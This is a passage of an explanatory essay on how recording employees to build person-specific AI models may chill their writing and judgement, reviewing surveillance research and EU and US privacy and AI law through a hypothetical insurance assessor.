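The older explanation of chilling effects is deterrence. It comes from American cases of the 1950s and 1960s in which the Supreme Court struck down sweeping anti-communist laws, and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave it its classic form in 1978. On this account, people weigh what they gain by speaking against the probability of a penalty multiplied by its severity. If a law is vague, cautious people stay silent even when speaking would have been safe.

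Suppose Lena's manager used to read one in fifty of her notes, and software now processes all of them and lets anyone with access search them again in five years. Somebody is then far more likely to find a careless sentence, so deterrence predicts that she will write more carefully. But if she believes the company's promise never to use the notes against her, the expected penalty is close to zero and she should write as freely as before. Deterrence also predicts that she will be careful only about things that could get her into trouble. She might leave out that she settled a claim in two minutes before lunch, but she would have no reason to hide a harmless rule of thumb.

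Penney (2025), in *Chilling Effects*, rejects this as a general account because people rarely know the law well and often don't calculate. Penney proposes a conformity theory instead, in which people who feel watched move towards the norms of the group they identify with, often without noticing. In an interview (Hendrix, 2026), Penney attributes this to evolution, arguing that people who broke with their group in the face of a threat were less likely to survive. Four things strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, personalisation (how closely the threat targets the individual) and the power of whoever is watching.

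Lena's arrangement has all four. The recording runs all day, she cannot see what the system infers, the result is a model of her alone, and the company pays her salary. The conformity theory therefore predicts an effect even if she trusts the company completely, including on harmless matters. She would begin to write, and perhaps to decide, the way she thinks a good assessor should. It would hardly matter whether anyone opened the notes, as long as she felt that someone might.

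Which way a person changes would depend on the group they identify with. If Lena identifies with colleagues who pride themselves on catching fraud, being watched could make her harsher. Penney uses the same reasoning to explain why surveillance can push some groups towards extremism. The theory's main weakness is that unless researchers can say in advance which group a person will follow, they can describe almost any change as conformity afterwards.

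Chen (2026), in *Book review*, finds the theory convincing, with one reservation about the book's heavy reliance on American cases. This reservation matters here because much of the evidence concerns the American government, while Lena's observer is a company in Europe.

The two theories may both be partly right, and Penney accepts that research has weakened deterrence without fully discrediting it. One way to separate them would be to convince people that they won't be penalised. The result would favour deterrence if the effect disappeared and conformity if it persisted. Most researchers have instead studied whether there is an effect at all.

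### Searching and speaking online

It is hard to measure what people refrain from doing, because nobody can observe what they would otherwise have done. Asking them doesn't solve this, since anyone can claim to have held back. The strongest studies therefore randomly assign which participants are made to feel watched.

In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 827 people representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. "Dataveillance" is their word for the automated, continuous collection and analysis of digital traces. Every three days for six weeks, an app showed each person a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. A random draw decided whether both mentioned data collection. For example, one version of an article reported a new abortion ban in some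 American states, and the other reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban.

After the versions about data collection, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information on the subject were 13% lower, and the odds that they would answer a personal question about it were 23% lower. Searching counted only if they pasted a link to what they found, so the researchers measured some behaviour as well as attitudes.

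These effects are small and somewhat puzzling. The articles raised people's sense of being watched online by only 0.04 points, less than a quarter of the fall in their comfort with sharing opinions. One possible reason is that a story about women deleting their apps makes that subject seem dangerous even if it barely changes people's general sense of being watched, which would fit deterrence rather well.

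The estimated effect on comfort with sharing opinions also varied between people, from a fall of about 0.5 points to a small rise. People who happened to receive more of the articles over the six weeks were less comfortable searching, but not reliably less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. This could mean that the effects don't accumulate, but the test was weak because the random draws gave most people a similar number of articles.

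The best-known evidence about real behaviour comes from the period around June 2013, when newspapers published documents Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in an earlier article also called *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after them. Using a statistical model that allowed for the existing trend, Penney estimated an immediate drop of more than 30%, and concluded from further analysis that the effect lasted.

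Those effects are large and based on a very large number of page views, but the design cannot rule out other causes. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing had happened two months earlier. Penney compared the articles with other security-related pages and with Wikipedia's most popular ones, but acknowledges that a true control group was impossible because online surveillance could affect everyone. In a separate survey, 415 people rated how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly toward the unlikely end.

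Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker similarly analysed Google searches in 41 countries. Searches fell for terms that people considered personally sensitive or likely to get them into trouble with the government, though by less on average than the Wikipedia views. Other researchers found that visits to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose after June 2013. So some people may have moved these searches to a more private service instead of giving them up.

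Experiments on speech have been smaller. In 2016 the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people a mock Facebook post about American air strikes and reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity. The reminder mainly silenced people who thought their opinion was unpopular, most of all those who considered the surveillance justified. In a later experiment with 540 Americans, Stoycheff compared a notice about tracking cookies with one about content moderation. Both made people feel worse, but only the tracking notice made them hold back.

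Personal threats seem to deter people more than general ones. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, compared several scenarios and found that government surveillance and legal notices addressed to the individual had the greatest effect. People also held back when someone in their social network received a legal notice. If the company questioned one of Lena's colleagues over something in their notes, the rest of the team would probably start writing differently.

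Several studies have found little or no sign that people hold back. After Germany introduced a law against online hate speech, which critics expected to discourage debate, researchers examined more than seven million comments on ten Facebook pages. The share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, but people did not write fewer comments or change their tone. A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong found that the national security law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Respondents who opposed the government feared the law more, guarded their privacy more closely and took part in politics more. In an experiment with 500 Austrian students, learning how companies collect data did not make them hold back.

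These studies measure page views, comfort ratings and survey answers, which would be hard to average into one figure. The nearest meta-analyses concern a much simpler cue, a picture of watching eyes. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled experiments on generosity and found that the pictures made no difference. In 2019 Keith Dear and colleagues pooled 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft, and found that the pictures cut it by about a third. A picture of eyes is a poor substitute for an employer, but if people had an innate tendency to conform whenever they felt watched, as Penney suggests, the results should be more consistent.

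### Monitoring at work

Most of this research concerns governments and websites that know little about any one person, whereas Lena's observer controls her pay and sees nearly everything she does at her desk.

Daniel Ravid, Tara Behrend and colleagues pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people in a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work, published in *Personnel Psychology*. They found no sign that monitored people worked better, as the correlation between monitoring and performance was −0.01. The correlation with stress was small, at 0.11. If half of a workforce were monitored, about 55 in 100 of the monitored workers would report above-average stress, compared with about 45 in 100 of the others. Workers had better attitudes to monitoring when the organisation was open about it and intruded less.

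Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples and got the same two figures. They also found slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberate slacking. The two analyses share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

People may have changed how they work even when the average effect on performance is zero. Monitoring may speed up work that is easy to count and harm work that depends on judgement, so that the two effects cancel out. People may also do more of whatever the system records and less of everything else. Lena could improve her recorded work by writing longer notes in the ten minutes she used to spend helping a trainee.

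Few of the studies in these meta-analyses involved anything like a modern AI system. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) compared algorithmic and human monitoring in four experiments with 1,195 people. In one, participants came up with theme park ideas while a research assistant or an AI supposedly watched them, then heard that they weren't producing enough. More than 30% of those with the AI criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those with the human. People under algorithmic monitoring also came up with fewer ideas in the two experiments that measured this, and across the experiments they generally felt they had less autonomy.

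In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They were less inclined to resist an algorithm when its purpose was to help them develop rather than to evaluate them. This is fairly good news for Lena's employer, which says it is capturing her judgement rather than evaluating it, but only as long as she believes that. Meta also promised that its keystroke programme would not assess performance, and its staff still organised a petition. Experiments with short tasks and imagined jobs also can't show how people feel about an algorithm after two years.

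People also describe themselves differently to an AI. In 2025 Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse published 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. When people thought an AI rather than a human would assess them, such as for a job or a college place, they presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and feelings, because they believed an AI values analysis. When the researchers led them to question that belief, the difference shrank.

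This may be the most worrying result for a person-specific model. Colleagues come to Lena with hard claims partly because she has a feel for them. If she assumes a machine favours logic, she will turn her hunches into arguments. Nobody has to threaten her, and she might even think she is helping. However, an applicant has more reason to impress than she does, and nobody knows how long the habit would last in a diary she has to write every day.

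### What people tell chatbots

People who want something from an AI, such as advice, often tell it a great deal. Does it matter whether they think it will remember?

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness. The chatbot introduced itself to about half of them as a friendly stranger that would remember nothing. It introduced itself to the rest as a companion that would remember, and on the second day it showed them their previous conversation.

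When loneliness was the first topic, people rated their comfort with disclosing at 5.9 out of 7 with the "stranger" and 5.2 with the "companion". When hobbies came first, comfort did not differ reliably, and people were more eager to continue with the companion. They rated their own honesty about equally in both groups. Answers averaged 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, but that difference could be due to chance. The two differed in friendliness as well as memory, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The "stranger" also did not really forget, because the software logged every answer in both groups for debugging and word counts, although the researchers did not read them.

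A larger experiment varied what a chatbot could recall. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and another's received a profile based on a questionnaire.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and said their conversations were becoming more intimate. Neither form of personalisation changed this. But the number of pieces of personal information the researchers counted in the messages rose by about 0.16 per session without personalisation and by about 0.25 with memory. Conversations averaged 3.3 pieces with memory and 3.0 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction.

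These counts were exploratory and the difference is small, but it is consistent with Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, in which an assistant with memory drew out more information about its users. It also suggests that people may tell a system more without noticing. After five days of ordinary use, all three groups thought it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI than they had at the start.

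The study can't show whether recording makes people hold back, because the researchers kept every participant's messages and had no unrecorded group for comparison. Interviews give some idea of what people leave out. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, half of them in states that ban abortion. Most thought useful answers were worth the privacy risk, and many gave sensitive details. But participants were wary of asking about abortion, and some were also wary of asking about sexually transmitted infections or sexual orientation. Few did more to protect themselves than share less or delete data.

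People can confide in a chatbot without believing that it cares. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) spoke to 21 users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Most did not believe that an AI could share their feelings, but they still disclosed more than they otherwise would have because it seemed to understand their situation and was helpful.

Being absorbed in a task has a similar effect. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computing students write emails and summarise documents with a chatbot. The students paid little attention to the names and addresses in the material until a panel highlighted them. The researchers had supplied the material, so the students had less to lose than if it had been their own.

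People seem to hold back when they can picture a particular harm, such as a prosecution, and otherwise say whatever gets them a good answer. This looks more like deterrence than conformity. But interviews can't detect changes that people don't notice, which are the ones the conformity theory predicts. Kaleva et al. and Cao et al. also interviewed only people who already used chatbots, so both studies missed anyone whom fear had kept away.

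### Do people get used to it?

Perhaps people forget about the recording. In *Design and feasibility of smartphone-based digital phenotyping for long-term mental health monitoring*, Huang, Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues (2025) followed 48 adolescents, 26 of whom had bipolar disorder, for up to 18 months. An app on their phones collected location, movement and phone use in the background and asked them to fill in a short survey three times a week. The app collected background data on 90% of days in the first 20 weeks and 94% in the last 19. Over the same period, the share of surveys that participants completed fell from 65% to 30%, although the researchers paid 50 cents for each one.

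Huang and colleagues think being observed probably changed the participants' behaviour very little. They cite research in which an observer's effect on hand-washing by hospital staff vanished within an hour of the observer leaving. But that finding doesn't show that people relax while observation continues, as it does in Lena's case. Their own study measured whether data arrived, not whether being observed changed the adolescents' behaviour.

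Over the six weeks of Festic and colleagues' study, participants became about 0.23 points more comfortable sharing opinions, a larger change than the drop caused by the articles about data collection. But they also became less willing to disclose personal details and felt more strongly that someone was watching them.

People plausibly stop thinking about silent sensors, because the sensors require no effort from them. But Lena has to remember the project every time she writes a daily note. If her effort falls the way the adolescents' did, the company will have complete screenshots but less and less explanation of her reasons. The model's account of why she decides as she does would then increasingly be guesswork.

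### What the model learns from a performance

Writing down reasons can change a person's thinking even if nobody else reads them. In 2011 Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies of nearly 3,500 people who had spoken while working on a task. Voicing their thoughts (the think-aloud method) slowed people down a little but didn't affect how well they did. Describing or explaining what they were doing did affect it, usually for the better. Lena's daily notes are explanations, so writing them can change the thinking they record.

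Explaining a judgement doesn't always improve it. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate strawberry jams. Students who first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who simply rated them. Wilson and Schooler argued that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, which aren't necessarily the ones that drive their preferences. The experiment was small and rating jam is different from insurance work, but an experienced assessor may well know things that she can't easily explain.

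Suppose Lena refuses a claim because the claimant's story sounded rehearsed. That reason would look weak in writing, so she notes instead that the invoice had no date, which is also true. Over two years she sees 100 claims with undated invoices, refuses the 40 whose stories sounded rehearsed, and pays the other 60. A model trained only on her notes would refuse all 100 and get 60 of them wrong. Trainees who read her notes would also learn to look for dates. A model trained on her decisions as well might infer from the 60 payments that the missing date wasn't the real reason, but it could identify the real reason only if the call transcripts contained some trace of it.

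The other possibility is that she changes the decision to fit the reason. She can't defend her hunch in writing, so she pays the claim. The model would then predict her decisions correctly, but only as she makes them while being recorded. Its score of 0.93 would not reveal this, because the company recorded both the training and test claims during the same project. Unlike model drift, which builds up as a person changes, this error could be there from the first day.

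The company might prefer the new Lena. A hunch that a story is rehearsed can come from expertise or from prejudice against people with a certain accent, so having to give reasons could make her fairer. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on this in 1999. They concluded that having to justify oneself encourages careful thought only when people know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves, to an audience whose views they don't know and which cares about how they reach a decision. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to drift towards it. When they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did.

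Lena writes her notes at the end of the day, after she has made her decisions, for an employer whose preferences she knows well, which is close to the worst arrangement. The company could instead ask her to write two lines before each decision, including what would change her mind, and tell her that "I have a bad feeling about this one" is an acceptable entry.

### How to measure it

To measure how much recording changes its assessors, a company would need data from before the recording starts. Its old claim files show what each assessor decided and how long it took. If 40 assessors take part, the company could draw lots for the month each one starts being recorded. The decisions of those still waiting would show what was changing anyway, because of new policies or a bad winter. Penney could not make this comparison for Wikipedia, because everyone heard about the surveillance at once.

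The effects in this research are mostly small, so detecting them takes a lot of data. Suppose the assessors refuse 30% of hard claims and recording changes that by five percentage points. By a standard rule of thumb, the company would need about 1,300 claims with recording and 1,300 without to detect the change reliably. Lena handles perhaps five hard claims a week, or about 500 in two years. Even if she spent half of that time unrecorded, the company could reliably detect only a shift of roughly 12 points or more in her decisions. It could detect a five-point shift across all 40 assessors within a few months, but it would not know whether Lena was typical.

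Written reasons are harder to study, because an unrecorded assessor may not write any. Lena could keep notes every day and learn each morning, by a random draw, whether that day's notes will go into the archive or stay with her. If she mentions doubt or instinct more often on private days, the archive is missing some of her reasoning. To compare the two sets while keeping the private notes private, a program on her own computer could count such phrases and report only the totals. A company that secretly kept the private notes would get better data once, but probably not again.

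The company could also test whether Lena's stated reasons are her real ones by giving her pairs of invented claims that differ in one detail, such as whether the invoice has a date. If she says that dates matter but decides both claims in a pair the same way, the date is not affecting her decision. She would know that these were tests and might take more care than usual, but it is harder to keep up a false reason over 50 pairs than in one note.

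The same project could help separate deterrence from conformity. The company could give a random half of the assessors a binding agreement, negotiated with staff representatives, that nobody may use their notes in disputes or appraisals. If their notes became franker than their colleagues', fear of a penalty was part of the problem, and the company could address it by extending the agreement to everyone. If their notes stayed just as polished, a stronger guarantee would not be enough, and the company should probably give the notes less weight when it trains the model.

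## What does the law cover, and where does it stop?

Lena and her colleagues would need such an agreement less if the law already limited what a company may infer from an employee's notes. She works in the European Union, which has some of the strictest rules in the world, but their drafters were thinking more about databases, credit scores and cameras than about models of one person. Her legal protection therefore depends largely on whether a system's guess about her counts as information about her.

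### Is an inference personal data?

The GDPR protects only personal data, so it covers the statement "distrusts repair estimates without photographs" only if that statement relates to Lena. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has come close to settling whether it does. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. The examining body refused, arguing that the script was not personal data. In *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are both the candidate's personal data, which the candidate may in principle see. The Court reasoned that answers show what a candidate knows and sometimes how the candidate thinks and judges. It also held that opinions, like facts, can be personal data if their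 content, purpose or effect links them to the person.

Lena's daily notes reveal far more of her thinking than an exam script would. The examiner's comments are the closest parallel to inferred data, because someone else wrote them about Nowak after reading his work. By the same reasoning, a sentence that software writes about Lena is her personal data, even if it is only a guess.

An older ruling gives the company a possible counter-argument. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis behind the decisions. The Court held that the facts about them in the file were personal data but the legal analysis was not. Lena's employer could argue the same about a stored line such as "this policy does not cover gradual leaks", which concerns insurance, but could hardly do so for a line about how Lena decides.

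The CJEU returned to opinions in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments on compensation. It replaced their names with codes that only it could match to people, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the comments related to their authors because they reflected personal opinions. However, Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) points out that coded data is not always personal data for the organisation that receives it. That depends on whether the recipient could realistically identify the people. The organisation that collects the data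 must still tell people at that point who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them.

So the company has to tell Lena about the software vendor from the start, even if the vendor sees only notes by "Assessor 14". The vendor might still argue that the notes are not personal data in its hands and that it can train its own products on them. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* describes this as an open question for AI developers generally. The vendor's argument gets weaker as identification gets cheaper. An AI agent that can identify a forum user for a few dollars could probably identify a former roofer who handled the harbour flood claims.

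Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights are personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a large language model stores only statistical relations between fragments of words, so it holds no personal data, though its answers may contain some. In an opinion later that year, the EDPB rejected a general exemption of this kind.

### Sensitive facts that nobody supplied

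Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. These cover ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. An organisation may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

In 2022 the CJEU held that Article 9 also covers data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation, known in the case as OT, to declare private interests for publication online, including information about his partner. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation.

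In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court went further and held that the protection applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the customer may be buying for someone else.

These rulings fit Lena's case closely. The stored statement "may be having fertility treatment" is health data about her, even though nobody at the company wanted to know, and even in the version of the story where the injections were her sister's. Her general agreement to the recording did not mention health, so the company would struggle to show that she had explicitly consented.

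It is harder to say whether her calendar and the screenshot of the parental leave policy were health data before the system combined them. If data is sensitive whenever a good enough model could infer something sensitive from it, almost any two-year record is sensitive in full, and the special category no longer separates sensitive data from the rest. The Court has not set a clear limit. A workable one would probably depend on what an organisation infers, or makes easy for others to infer, and not on everything a model could infer.

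The list also leaves out much of what a person-specific model is meant to capture, such as judgement, mood, patience and susceptibility to pressure. A record that Lena gives way if asked three times would be ordinary personal data, although it could be more useful to an employer in a pay negotiation than her religion.

### Profiling and automated decisions

Under the GDPR, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance their performance at work, health or reliability. Profiling is generally legal, but Article 22 restricts the decisions that may follow from it. A person has the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires the decision, a law allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation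 must still offer human review and a chance to contest the decision.

The GDPR limits decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for companies to avoid those limits by having a manager click "approve". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman who was then refused a loan, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

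The personnel department's list names 130 people who might resign. If managers deny training to nearly everyone on it without looking further, the flag itself probably counts as the decision, and the company needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. If they talk to each person and often disregard the flag, Article 22 probably does not apply. A court could check this by comparing the list with what the managers did.

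In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian mobile operator that had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

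Lena could therefore ask which records put her on the list, and whether she would have been on it without the notes from her depression. The company might not know. It could run the model again without those notes, which would answer the second question. It could also have the model generate an explanation, but a fluent explanation written afterwards is poor evidence of what produced the flag.

### What Lena can demand to see and correct

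The right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies only to automated decisions, but under the general right of access Lena can ask at any time for a copy of her personal data and for information about how the company uses it.

| What the company holds | Legal status | What Lena can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Her daily notes | Personal data | A copy, but not a rewrite of what she honestly wrote |
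| Screenshots and keystrokes | Personal data, some of it possibly sensitive | A copy, with other people's details protected |
| Stored inferences | Personal data, sensitive if they reveal her health, for example | A copy, and correction if they are wrong |
| Saved answers to "what would Lena decide?" | Personal data | A copy, and an explanation if an automated decision follows |
| The weights of her own model | Very likely personal data | Information about their use, though nobody can read them |
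| The weights of the shared assistant | Depends on whether anyone could extract information about her | Possibly nothing |

Correction works differently for notes and inferences. *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak*, another commentary by Thomas Helbing, discusses the limits Nowak set on correction. A wrong exam answer is an accurate record of what the candidate wrote, so the candidate cannot have it corrected later. Likewise, Lena cannot have an old note corrected just because she has changed her mind.

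An inference can be false from the start. Suppose the system stored "is unsure about water damage, 0.6" because she spent four minutes on the phone. She can ask the company to correct it, but the company may reply that 0.6 was only an estimate. The GDPR requires accurate data but provides no test for when an estimate about someone's state of mind is inaccurate. The right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed would help, because the company would have to justify its method as well as the statement.

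The right to take data elsewhere is narrower still. It covers data the person provided. European regulators interpret this to include records of the person's activity, but not conclusions drawn from the data. If the company relies on Lena's consent, she could take her notes to her new employer in a reusable format, but not the list of inferences.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how people use them, whether or not the systems process personal data. It bans a few uses and imposes duties on others it classes as high-risk. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that this year's amendments did not suspend them.

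| Rule | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation that distorts people's choices and causes significant harm | A system finds the deceptive message most likely to make a tired employee give up her pension rights | In force |
| Ban on social scoring | A score based on Lena's conduct at work leads to worse treatment in an unrelated part of her life | In force |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | Software infers her anger from her voice on calls | In force, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
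| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | Police rate her risk of offending from her personality profile | In force |
| Duties for high-risk systems at work | Managers use her model to evaluate her | Postponed to December 2027 |

Each ban has limits. The manipulation ban requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, so it would not cover an assistant that nudges Lena to skip lunch. The crime prediction ban still allows software to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts about a crime.

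The emotion ban applies only to biometric data, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from such data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotions from the rhythm of someone's keystrokes, but not from the content of a text. Lena's employer may not analyse the pauses in her typing for distress, but the ban does not prevent it from analysing a note in which she writes that she can't trust her own decisions any more, even though the note reveals far more. The GDPR would still treat an inference of depression from the note as health data, so the company would need a separate justification under Article 9.

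The high-risk rules are broader and cover AI systems meant for deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on personal traits, or monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow human oversight and make their systems suitably accurate. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system.

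A model that only answers trainees' questions about old claims might fall outside these rules, but it would fall within them if a manager used it to judge whether Lena's decisions were getting worse. Because the duties depend on the intended use, a company that changes the use without telling anyone could overlook them. It could also overlook the GDPR's test for a new purpose.

### What the Digital Omnibus changes

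In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its two main parts have progressed at different speeds.

The part on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the regulation postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit. Lena's employer therefore has more than a year longer before the duties apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the regulation widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias in AI systems. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial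 intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

The data protection part of the Digital Omnibus is still a proposal, so the GDPR has not changed. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have helped the vendor holding Assessor 14's notes. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this in October. Their position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds rules on replacing names with codes.

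The governments do want to make AI training easier. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), they would let companies with a legitimate interest train on personal data without consent, though people could object. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations over the final text will follow.

Two of the Commission's proposed changes would affect Lena directly. The campaign group European Digital Rights analysed both in a position paper (EDRi, 2026). One would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An early draft from the member states dropped that change, and EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

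The other would give organisations more grounds to refuse, delay or charge for access requests, for example if a request did not relate exclusively to data protection. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that employers could use this to turn down requests from staff and their unions. Lena is most likely to ask for the inferences about her during a dispute about pay or work, so her employer could say that data protection was not her only reason. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study also concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

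### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. A 1986 law restricts intercepting electronic communications, but employers can usually rely on an employee's consent or on an exception for ordinary business. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits the medical questions an employer may ask, but how it treats a model that guesses the answers is much less clear. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance saying that the law on credit reports also covers files and scores about workers that employers buy from outside companies, but it withdrew the guidance in 2025.

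Around 20 US states have general privacy laws, but nearly all exclude the data employers hold about their staff. California's law covers that data, and it counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, abilities or aptitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a business must disclose such inferences on request, even those it generated itself. Unlike the GDPR, the California statute mentions inferences, so Lena could cite it if she worked in Sacramento.

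Under Californian regulations that took effect in January 2026, a business must assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer an employee's ability, reliability, health or behaviour from systematic observation, even if no decision about the employee follows. From January 2027, the state will also require notice and other safeguards when employers use automated tools to replace human judgement in important decisions such as hiring.

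Other state laws deal with particular kinds of data or monitoring. New York employers must give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring but need not limit it. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of a face or hand. People can sue for fixed sums, so companies take the law seriously. It would cover a voiceprint Lena's employer made from her calls, but not what she says on them, how she types or what a model concludes about her.

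### Neural data laws

Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to protect data from the nervous system, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Their definitions differ. Colorado covers biological data, including neural data, only when someone uses it or intends to use it for identification, which leaves out many readings of mood or attention. California has no such condition, but its definition excludes information inferred from non-neural data. In California, a headband that detects Lena's concentration from electrical signals would produce neural data, but software that estimates it from her screenshots would not.

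Chile went further by amending its constitution in 2021 to require the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain recordings of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets and objected to the company keeping his data. But the case concerned electrical readings of the brain, so an employee whose company models her from her diary could not rely on the ruling with much confidence.

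UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers neural data and other data used to infer mental states, such as eye movements. It warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity or build profiles of staff, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. The recommendation comes closer to Lena's situation than the American definitions do, but it is not binding, and governments decide how much of it to put into law.

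### Does the law miss the moment when people start to trust a model?

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that existing law mostly regulates data, decisions and actions, and misses the step between collecting data and making a decision, when people come to trust a model's claim about someone's mind. For example, a therapist may start to see a patient as unwilling to follow treatment long before any formal decision. They also point out that when an employer simulates how staff would react to a new policy, this counts as management rather than research, so no ethics committee has to review it.

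Suppose Lena's manager reads "is unsure about water damage, 0.6" and quietly gives the flood claims to other assessors. She gets no letter, no automated decision is made, and she notices only that her work has become duller. On Bonagiri and colleagues' account, the law should cover little of this.

The stored statement is personal data, so the company has to process it fairly, keep it accurate and limit it to what the purpose requires. Systematic monitoring of staff usually requires a written assessment of its risks before it begins. If the manager relied heavily on the statement and the effect on Lena was significant, she could try to use the SCHUFA ruling. From December 2027, the AI Act will add duties for systems that evaluate workers. California already requires a risk assessment for the inference itself.

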